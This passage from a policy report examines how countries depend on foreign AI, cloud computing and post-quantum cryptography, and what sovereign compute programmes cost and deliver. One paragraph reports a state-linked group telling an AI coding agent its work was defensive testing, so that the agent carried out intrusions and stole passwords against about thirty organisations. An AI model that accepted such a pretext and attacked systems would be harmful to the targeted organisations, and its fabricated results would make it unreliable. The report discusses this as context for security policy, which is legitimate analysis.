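Bouke chose the 57 deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate worldwide proportions. A second person scored the same evidence and agreed fairly well on the maker test (a weighted kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), although countries near the threshold could fall on either side. Readiness correlated with other rankings of national cyber security, at up to 0.70. The ability to create post-quantum cryptography correlated at only 0.22 with one such ranking, too weak to distinguish from chance. A country can therefore look well prepared on the usual indices and still rely on foreigners for its post-quantum cryptography.

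Bouke counts foreign algorithms as a form of dependence, along with foreign vendors and the specialised hardware that stores keys. Relying on foreign algorithms is less dangerous than that suggests, because a published algorithm stays available even if a vendor refuses the next order. Knowing whether to trust the algorithm is harder. NIST withdrew one of its random-number standards in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. A country with no cryptographers of its own would have to rely on others to notice such a weakness.

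Only one country is in the "ready to adopt" group, which is more worrying. This suggests that countries that don't make post-quantum cryptography are rarely prepared to install it, even though they could do so without permission. Bouke finds that most countries outside the leading group have general cyber security strategies that don't mention post-quantum cryptography. Some run pilots of quantum key distribution, which sends keys over special optical links, without having deployed any post-quantum algorithm. Those links have a limited range and don't protect digital signatures, so they cannot replace a national migration to post-quantum cryptography.

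Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed change could take important systems down, and compares it to preparing for the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing. Rich organisations can pay for extra staff to avoid this. A small country's tax office may have to wait for its foreign supplier, leaving its long-lived records exposed in the meantime.

### Knowledge that only a few hold

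On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. They said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The next day Whitehouse confirmed on Britain's behalf that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work on lattices. He declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and referred questions about these details to the NSA. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

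Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They also consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when. Frontier AI models had thus produced exclusive knowledge about breaking codes, whether or not using it would require a quantum computer.

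There is a good case for holding back the details while so many systems remain exposed. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and publishing the method could change that. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, because otherwise outsiders have to work from hints.

Allies already have unequal access to the knowledge. Britain heard about the discoveries through its intelligence partnership, while EU countries worried that the United States had not given them full information, according to Ayna.az's *Avropa yeni kibertəhlükəsizlik təhdidlərindən qorxur* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected important information to reach Europe late. The companies say the discoveries do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so any government can order a move to those standards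 without knowing the weaknesses. But a government that doesn't know which algorithms are affected cannot tell which of its systems to replace first.

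## What does dependence cost a country without its own capability?

In December 2026, European officials feared that they would learn about weak codes too late. Earlier that year, they had seen how quickly Washington could cut off an American AI model. A sudden loss of service is the most visible harm from dependence. Other harms build up more slowly, through foreign law, political bargaining, suppliers' prices and the departure of skilled people.

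### When the service stops

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's two newest models did little immediate damage outside the United States. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) attributes this to the public having had access to Fable 5 for only a few days. The model was then unavailable for almost 19 days, about six times as long as it had been available, but customers could go back to older Claude models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that work stopped mid-task at businesses that had already built the new models into their daily operations. None of these accounts quantifies the loss.

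Organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in software may have suffered more. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, among the European bodies that lost access without notice. But ENISA was still negotiating for access days earlier, according to the same article, so it may have lost only the prospect of using the model. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

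Choosing a data centre in Europe did not protect customers. ActuIA reported that Amazon Web Services had confirmed revoking access for all users in all regions. The legal duty applied to Anthropic, so customers lost the models on every cloud at the same time.

Cutting off a model that had been on sale for three days shows little about how much harm a cut-off could do. The US government could send the same kind of letter about a model that hospitals had used for a year. Key compares this with the failure of a large cloud provider, which can disrupt banks and government services. Engineers can usually repair such a failure within hours, but they can't restore a service that a legal order has cut off.

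Sanctions can have a similar effect on one person. In February 2025 President Trump imposed them on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Microsoft cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff cited in the Associated Press report *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

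Microsoft (2025) said that it was in touch with the ICC during "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" but had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to journalists, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial is about the court as a whole, while the original report was about one man's account, so both could be true.

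In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further and told British MPs that the court had decided to end the service, according to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap* reports that the company later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it. It remains unclear who switched the account off, but both sides connect the loss to the American sanctions.

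A French judge at the court, Nicolas Guillou, has also lost access to American digital services because of sanctions, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council, which advises the French government, cites as another precedent Adobe's 2019 announcement that it would close Venezuelan accounts to comply with an executive order. Later that month, the US government gave Adobe a licence to continue. But the council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software is unlikely.

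### Foreign law on home soil

A state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its companies do abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Dublin therefore has to follow Irish law and may also have to obey an American order.

In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal, because the law at the time did not cover data held abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Prosecutors can now serve an order on the company in the United States, and its staff retrieve the data without needing approval from a court in the country where it is stored. The company can object that a foreign law forbids disclosure, but the Act's special procedure for such objections covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia.

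China's National Intelligence Law imposes a vaguer duty to help state intelligence, and a foreign customer has little hope of challenging a demand in a Chinese court.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how much of the world's computing this affects. They asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 built or planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. For each project, they looked for the nationality of the operator, defined as the company that ran the site or provided its cloud service.

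| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate a minority of the projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Richardson and colleagues treat investment as a rough measure of computing power and combine it with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States:

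American legal reach = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, American law could apply to about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. The figure may be too high because Chinese projects are underreported, or too low because some of the unidentified operators are probably American. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, so they exclude the large projects announced since then.

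Legal reach does not guarantee control, because an American order may conflict with the host country's law. The result depends on how far each government can enforce its demands and what the company chooses to do. Customers can also encrypt their files with keys that the provider does not hold. This works well for storage but less well for AI, since a model normally needs the unencrypted text of a document to summarise it.

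Encryption doesn't stop a provider from suspending the service. Milward told MPs that Microsoft sells a system that can run disconnected for a period, though only for certain kinds of work. The French council thinks keeping the machines in France might help the country negotiate, but would not prevent a shutdown of American services.

### Conditions attached to access

A foreign government that controls access to a technology can ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the demands to include security commitments, purchases from approved suppliers and less cooperation with China. In the Tony Blair Institute report *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) write that the United Arab Emirates has already accepted export controls and limits on collaboration with China in exchange for American computing power.

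Britain faced a smaller version of this pressure. It had signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in 2025, but the deal had been suspended by the February hearing. One MP described a concern that Washington might use technology talks to seek changes to Britain's digital services tax or its online safety law, and asked Milward whether he would support such changes. Milward said he knew of no such discussions involving Microsoft.

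Jonathan Legh-Smith, who runs the industry association UKQuantum, said British and American standards bodies had planned to work together on measuring the performance of quantum computers, but the work was hard to continue because staff had been told not to engage. Meanwhile, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave went ahead with their British data centres.

Some of the cost stays hidden. A government that fears losing access may drop a tax or a safety rule before anyone asks it to, and observers cannot easily tell this from an ordinary change of mind.

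### Prices and terms

A customer can become locked in to a supplier even when there are several competitors, because moving costs money. The cost includes rewriting software, retraining staff and paying egress fees, which cloud companies charge for transferring data out. If moving to a rival would cost a hospital group £3 million, and it plans to use the service for three more years, its present supplier can charge almost £1 million a year more than the rival before the move is worthwhile.

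Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, calls the cost of this dependence a "sovereignty tax" in TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Boost competes with the American companies, so he has an interest in describing it as severe. Domestic suppliers can also lock in their customers, and a domestic monopolist could charge just as much, although its profits would stay in the country and the government could regulate it more easily.

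Prices may also rise. The French council says developers have heavily subsidised access to powerful AI, and it expects this to change as OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public. A country that designs its services around today's prices could later find those services unaffordable, even if no government restricts access.

Suppliers also set other terms. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the filters. The precaution is sensible, but a foreign hospital with stricter privacy rules has little choice except to use an older model or another company's.

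### Where skilled people go

AI researchers tend to move to places with the largest computers and the best colleagues. When they leave, it becomes harder for their home country to build its own models, or even to judge the ones it buys. The French council says that France has very few places to work on frontier AI, apart from companies such as Mistral and AMI Labs, and that it is falling further behind in keeping and attracting specialists. Key warns that American companies may hire fewer people in London if British staff cannot use the newest models.

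The June directive would not necessarily have pushed people towards the United States, because it also covered foreigners living there. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. The French council sees a chance for Europe, Canada and Asia to recruit people affected by American restrictions. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 companies, predicted that the new restrictions would force scientists to relocate.

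A country can also lose control of its specialists' work even if they don't leave. DeepMind was founded in London and is still based there, but Google's parent company owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski count its best models as American. In quantum computing, the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics for about $1.1 billion. Legh-Smith told MPs that British quantum companies want to stay in the country, but that few British investors have the expertise to lead large funding rounds.

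### Weaker defences against better-armed attackers

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependence on foreign AI has become a national security problem. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. The strongest models make cyber attacks cheaper and faster.
2. Attackers can get similar tools whatever the producer states decide, by removing the safeguards from open-weight models or misusing ordinary commercial accounts.
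3. Defenders can use the strongest models to find flaws and respond to attacks.
4. A state that loses access to those models therefore faces stronger attackers with weaker defences.

Their main evidence for the first two steps is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and Anthropic is the only source for the account. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, after telling the agent that the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including stealing passwords and sorting the data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's results because it made some of them up.

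Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. It also found that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

The evidence that AI helps defenders is also mixed. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for its developers to fix it before attackers struck. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. But these organisations may also have larger budgets and better security teams, so the figure does not show how much of the saving came from AI.

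Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords. AI helps attackers find these weaknesses on a larger scale, but it does not yet let them into well-maintained systems. Woodward and Rogoyski say the danger from losing access lies in the future, and think a country short of money would almost certainly gain more protection today by improving basic security than by training a model. Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022, before any of these models existed.

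This concession considerably weakens the fourth step. Installing updates and checking logs does not require the best model. A dependent state also benefits when someone else uses a frontier model to find a flaw in shared software, since the developer usually sends the repair to users everywhere. However, nobody abroad is likely to check the software that a country wrote for its own tax office or power grid. Repairs can also show attackers where the flaw was, which exposes organisations that are slow to install them.

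The argument therefore applies best to a state that already maintains its systems well, has important software of its own and faces a capable foreign adversary. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks officials exaggerated the danger from Mythos. He counts at least four other countries that can hack as well as the United States, or nearly so, and thinks the American advantage comes more from skilled people than from tools. If he is right, a small state that loses access to a model but keeps its experts has lost less than Woodward and Rogoyski fear. But his count of capable countries supports their claim that American restrictions do not disarm serious attackers.

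### What a dependent country gets in return

Countries rely on foreign computing mainly because it is cheaper and better than what they could build. Song and colleagues point out that a few very large suppliers can spread their costs across customers worldwide, which lowers prices and pays for strong security and reliable service. Replacing them with a local project is also risky. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, in 12 per cent of the projects they studied.

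The Tony Blair Institute argues that failing to use frontier AI is a greater threat to sovereignty than depending on a foreign supplier. A country that holds back could end up with a less productive economy, poorer public services and weaker defences, and would then depend on countries that had moved faster. Song and colleagues expect states to fall behind mainly because they fail to use the models available to them. (A major donor to the institute is the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments.)

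This is a strong argument against refusing foreign AI altogether, but few governments propose that. Song and colleagues want countries to keep enough computing at home for healthcare and national security. It is also uncertain how much a country loses by adopting AI slowly, since the French council notes that the most advanced models do not necessarily bring large productivity gains yet. If the newest model adds little to the previous one, a country loses little if it adopts the new one late or if the US government cuts off access to it.

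The supplier's country would also lose from a cut-off. Technology is one of the largest American exports, and foreign customers provide a growing share of the AI developers' revenue. Milward told MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers "would not have a business for very long", and Microsoft has promised to defend its government customers in American courts. These incentives make frivolous cut-offs unlikely, although they did not prevent the one in June.

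How much a customer should pay for protection depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose a bank would lose £100 million in a cut-off, but could keep working through it by spending an extra £10 million a year. The extra spending is worthwhile on average only if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 per cent a year. The record suggests the risk is far lower for most ordinary software. It is harder to estimate for frontier models because the June 2026 cut-off is the only case of its kind.

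A government has reason to be more cautious than the bank, because one order could stop every bank in the country on the same day, leaving none able to help the others. The order would probably come during a political crisis.

### Rich allies and poor countries

Britain had some leverage in responding to American control. Milward called Britain probably Microsoft's second most important market. The CMA's *Invitation to comment* says the competition authority is investigating whether Microsoft has enough power over business software to justify special rules, which could include requirements on how the company behaves. Microsoft (2026) replied that it faces vigorous competition. Britain also has expert AI testers whose work American developers value. None of this won an exemption in June, but it gave British ministers something to bargain with afterwards.

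European customers have bargaining power too. Microsoft set up a new governance structure in the EU because customers there worried about American control, and Milward offered to include Britain. A country with a small market can't expect a company to reorganise itself for its customers.

In many poor countries, nobody has ever offered the service. Song and colleagues count about 160 countries with no data centre built for AI. Companies also have little commercial reason to adapt a model to a language whose speakers have little money. Woodward and Rogoyski's argument about cyber defence applies here too, because a ministry that cannot afford a frontier model is no better protected than one that has lost access to it.

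Poor countries also have fewer suppliers to choose from. Richardson and colleagues could link only American operators to investment in 26 countries, only Chinese operators in eight, and both in five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. The true number hosting both is higher, since Malaysia does too, but most governments probably cannot use competition between American and Chinese companies to get better terms.

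China offers complete systems at low prices. Song and colleagues say this makes AI cheaper to adopt but ties the buyer to Chinese technology and standards. A health ministry with no other affordable offer may reasonably accept the reach of Chinese intelligence law in exchange for a working data centre.

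## What do sovereign computing programmes buy?

Governments that worry about dependence have spent mostly on computers. Of the sovereign AI projects launched in the first half of 2026, 80 per cent were for infrastructure such as data centres and 5 per cent for national datasets, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The projects usually give a country more control over who uses the computers and what happens to the data on them, but most of the chips are still American.

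### How the index counts projects

These figures come from CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which covers every country except the United States and China. CNAS includes a project if it passes three tests:

- A government supports it with money, land, computing time or something else of value, and has recorded this in a law, contract or similar document.
- Its stated aim is to build up domestic AI for the sake of security, the economy or culture.
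- It involves a substantial computing facility, model or dataset. Where the budget is public, the government's part must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

CNAS keeps these minimums low so that poor countries' projects count too, and leaves out governments that merely buy ready-made AI services.

By June 2026 CNAS had counted 184 projects. More than three-fifths named a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American partner, so about half of all projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

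The share of CNAS entries with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between the April and August editions. Some of the rise comes from gaps in the data rather than growing independence. CNAS's rules count chip suppliers as partners, even without a formal partnership. But its entry for A.X K1, a language model that a group led by South Korea's SK Telecom trained on Nvidia H200s, lists only Korean partners. The entry for a planned health supercomputer in Spain lists only Spanish and EU partners because nobody has said whose chips it will use.

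The spending totals are even less reliable, because they mix announcements with money that governments have spent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, or about $885,000 for each of its roughly 4,000 GPUs. That cannot be the price of the machine alone, and the $3.54 billion matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its whole government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027.

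### What the national programmes have to show

Woodward and Rogoyski are the source for most of the Gulf figures here.

| Programme | Money | What it has by late 2026 | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €1 billion of EU money committed; about €30 billion hoped for | A call for bids | Accelerators |
| United Arab Emirates | A reported $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Abu Dhabi's government cloud; the open-weight Falcon models | Chips and a cloud operator |
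| Saudi Arabia's Humain | More than $100 billion planned | Arabic-language models; US permission to buy 35,000 chips | Chips |
| India | About $1.2 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | Some 38,000 GPUs for subsidised rent; the Sarvam and Param2 models | Chips and some capital |
| Japan | Second only to the Emirates or ahead of them, depending on what counts | Subsidised domestic clouds; trial chips from the chipmaker Rapidus | Most accelerators; some chipmaking tools |
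| Kenya | $1 billion announced by Microsoft and G42 | A hosting agreement and geothermal power | Chips, operator and capital |
| Australia (quantum) | A$940 million | A stake in the company PsiQuantum | Quantum chips |

The EU opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres that it wants running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). An earlier version of the plan had about 100,000 accelerators per site. At that size, seven sites would have about 700,000 in total, compared with the roughly 550,000 already in SpaceX's Colossus 2.

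*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion article from the European think tank Open Future, explains how the gigafactories are financed. A regulation adopted early in 2026 lets the EU either help pay for construction or promise to buy computing time, and the Commission chose the second. Private investors must find the €4–5 billion or more that each site needs. Once a site is running, the EU will buy time on it worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match this. For equipment costing €3.5 billion, public customers would commit about €1.2 billion, roughly a third. Taxpayers are therefore protected if a site never opens, but investors carry more of the risk and need other customers.

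The EU has committed €1 billion to AI gigafactories so far, and another €4 billion depends on its budget for the years after 2027. With matching national money, public funding would reach the €10 billion reported in Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Private investors would provide the other €20 billion of the €30 billion total. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips would still be American.

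No bids for the AI gigafactories had arrived by 22 October, when Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was 12 November (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026) and companies rarely submit bids of this size three weeks early. Portugal had offered to buy up to €200 million of computing time at its proposed site, and in November Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

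A more serious problem is that the gigafactory tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as main customers, and the services they sell from the site may fall outside the tender's sovereignty conditions. Bidders must explain how they will attract more European customers over time. The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which it first announced with the aim of tripling Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years. According to the Commission's impact assessment, data centre owners often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster. American companies could therefore end up renting the added capacity.

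The EU already owns some powerful machines. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) lists JUPITER, in Germany, among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, and reports that a French machine of the same class is expected in 2027. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

In the Gulf, money has been easier to get than permission to buy chips. Humain is aiming for 2,200 megawatts of data centres. The 35,000 chips that the US government authorised in 2025 would use around 70 megawatts, or 3 per cent of that target, assuming about 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling.

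India has 11 projects, more than any other country in the index. Its government subsidises GPU time so that researchers and start-ups can pay as little as 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) an hour. At that price, running eight GPUs around the clock for a month would cost a start-up about $4,400. India still imports the chips, but the subsidy directly addresses the high prices that keep many developers in poorer countries from renting compute.

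Japan is attempting the hardest layer, advanced chip manufacturing. Its government has put billions of dollars into Rapidus, which made its first trial transistors with a leading-edge process in 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. Success would give Japan an alternative to factories in Taiwan, though Rapidus relies on technology from IBM and lithography machines from ASML. The company would also need customers with good chip designs.

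Kenya offers foreign companies a site and geothermal electricity for a data centre. CNAS describes two 2026 projects, in Ghana and South Africa, as the first sub-Saharan computing projects in its index, so the index evidently excludes the Kenyan campus. Excluding it seems right if sovereignty means control, but a country can still gain jobs, tax revenue and a faster connection from a data centre it doesn't control.

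### Australia's stake in a quantum computer

In April 2024 the Australian and Queensland governments agreed to put A$940 million, then about US$600 million, into PsiQuantum through shares, grants and loans. The company is based in California, and Australian physicists helped to found it. In return, it promised to open a regional headquarters in Brisbane and build a large error-corrected quantum computer there, aiming to finish it by the end of 2027. No company had built such a machine by late 2026.

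The deal gives Australia only part of the "sovereign capability" that one of Roberson's interviewees wanted. PsiQuantum will run the machine, so Australia's role is closest to hosting. The company's chips come from a GlobalFoundries factory in New York State, so a repair or a second machine may depend on American parts. PsiQuantum is also planning a machine in Chicago with support from the state of Illinois.

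The investment may still turn out well. Investors valued PsiQuantum at $7 billion in September 2025, more than twice its 2021 value, so the governments' shares have probably gained on paper. The project could also bring Australian specialists home. But owning shares does not guarantee the two governments time on PsiQuantum's computer, and they have bet heavily on one of several competing designs. Australian companies with rival designs complained that they had no fair chance to bid for the money.

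### What "sovereign" products change

Many governments buy a finished product instead of designing a programme. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main sovereignty products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found that the products increase local control over machines and data, but often change how a country depends on these companies without ending that dependence. The review relies on public announcements, so it cannot show how well the products work in practice. Stanford HAI, which published it, has received money from all of these companies except OpenAI, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. Neither tie is an obvious reason to criticise the companies' products.

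Nvidia sells an "AI factory", a complete data centre design with chips, networking and software. Some can be running within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries with one built or under way, often with a national telephone company as the operator. Telconet in Ecuador, for example, uses its AI factory for public safety in cities. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. A local operator makes it harder for a foreign court to get the data, but the buyer would have to rewrite a lot of software to switch to another company's chips. American export controls can also delay delivery, as they did with the Nvidia chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

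Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell three kinds of sovereign cloud:

1. The American company runs the cloud but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access.
2. A local organisation runs the cloud with the American company's technology. In France, S3NS uses Google's and belongs mostly to the defence company Thales, while Bleu, a joint venture of two French companies, uses Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has EU-based staff and is separate from the rest of its network, but Amazon owns it, so it offers less protection from American law.
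3. The customer gets a disconnected system on its own premises, which cleared local staff manage. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the usual buyers.

Microsoft and Amazon promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an admission that technical controls do not remove the American government's legal reach.

OpenAI offers access to its models through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which had 18 partnerships by June 2026. About half included data centres from its Stargate building programme, and six covered only education. Iceland contributed language data instead of money. Partners can adapt the models to local needs, but they cannot inspect or change the underlying system. OpenAI can also change its plans, and it has shelved the British part of Stargate.

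The products protect a customer against some threats better than others:

| Product | A foreign demand for data | An order to stop the service | A refusal to sell new chips or updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-run cloud with extra controls | Some protection, if the customer holds the keys | Little | None |
| Locally run cloud | Strong | Some, until the software needs updates | None |
| Disconnected cloud | Strong | Strong at first | None |
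| Nvidia AI factory with a local operator | Strong | Strong | None |
| OpenAI for Countries | Little, even with local storage | Little | None |

The last column supports the Stanford finding, but the finding understates how useful some of these products are. A closed model can become unavailable within hours, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own Nvidia chips could keep going for years after a ban on new sales, which is long enough to negotiate or find another supplier. A hospital that buys a closed model with local data storage could still lose access suddenly, even if the seller calls both products "sovereign".

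Smaller local companies sell sovereign products too. The European Central Bank chose the French company OVHcloud as the sovereign cloud provider for its digital euro project. Sovereign Australia AI plans a model for Australian users but relies on Nvidia chips, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that every company of this kind they reviewed had some important foreign dependence. The US government also uses the term "sovereign AI". Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes a US programme to help partners build it with American technology, in which the partners set the rules for using a system but the chips, cloud and frontier models remain American.

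### Leaving a foreign provider

Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, has gone further than most public bodies in replacing Microsoft software. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source email software. By the end of that year almost 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax offices had switched to LibreOffice, while the rest still needed Word or Excel for specialised programs. The state's digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, against a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost in about seven months. These figures exclude the time staff lost during the change. Some employees also complained about email failures.

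A government can also abandon its own software, as Munich did. The city spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers from Windows to its own version of Linux and reported savings of more than €10 million. Staff complained about incompatible documents and slow support, and in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an estimated cost of about €50 million. Supporters of Linux blamed the problems on how the city organised its computer departments.

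Both governments were replacing office software, which has had good alternatives for years. A public body that wants to leave a frontier AI provider also has to find enough accelerators, and may have to accept a weaker model.

### A budget for training and a budget for inference

Sovereignty in training is the ability to build a competitive model without an outsider's permission, and sovereignty in inference is the ability to keep a good model running, whoever built it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most of the money announced for sovereign AI goes towards training, although analysts think that most of the economic value comes from inference.

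Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of 100,000 accelerators at $3–5 billion and their power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. This matches Epoch AI's figures if the price covers only the hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists the original Colossus at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, or $3.5 billion and 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips. A complete data centre costs more. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of almost $40 billion per gigawatt, their own example would cost $5–7 billion.

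| | 100,000 accelerators | 2,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $3–5 billion | $60–100 million |
| Complete data centre | $5–7 billion | $100–145 million |
| Power | 130–180 megawatts | About 3 megawatts |
| Time to train a model with 10^26 operations | About a month | About four years |

(The smaller figures are simply 2 per cent of the larger ones, and a small buyer may not get the same discounts. The training times assume H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Newer chips are faster, but each costs more and uses more power.)

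The smaller cluster could still train a respectable model. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so for 10 trillion tokens the total is:

6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

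That is a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations in the table. Better methods halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a training run that would take the small cluster four years today might take six months with the methods available two years from now, but the leaders would also have advanced by then. CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

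A weaker model can be good enough for a particular job. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

A cluster of 2,000 accelerators is most useful for running models. A model like A.X K1 needs about two operations per active parameter to process a token. If each H100 sustained a tenth of its peak speed, the cluster could process some 3 million tokens a second. At 2,000 tokens per request, roughly three pages of text, it could answer about 43 million requests in an eight-hour day, or 86 for each worker in a government with 500,000 office workers. AI agents use many more tokens. If one task took 5 million, the cluster could complete only about 17,000 tasks in the same eight hours. It also could not run a closed model unless the developer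 agreed to supply it.

Woodward and Rogoyski put independent testing and skilled staff at tens of millions of dollars a year, and adapting a model to a national language at less than $10 million. A four-year budget might look like this:

- data centre: $100–145 million
- staff and testing, at $20 million a year: $80 million
- two adapted models: $10 million
- electricity, at $100 per megawatt-hour: about $10 million

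The total is $200–245 million, or $50–60 million a year. A middle-sized country that wants to protect its most important services can afford this, but it is still a lot of money for a poor one. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million and hopes to serve 300 researchers at five or more institutions by its third year.

### Waste, energy and water

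Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI can lead to protectionism and to public investment that duplicates other projects or attracts too few users to justify it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. The risk of waste is greatest for accelerators because they lose value quickly. If a $100 million cluster lasts four years and half of it sits idle, the owner wastes about $12.5 million a year.

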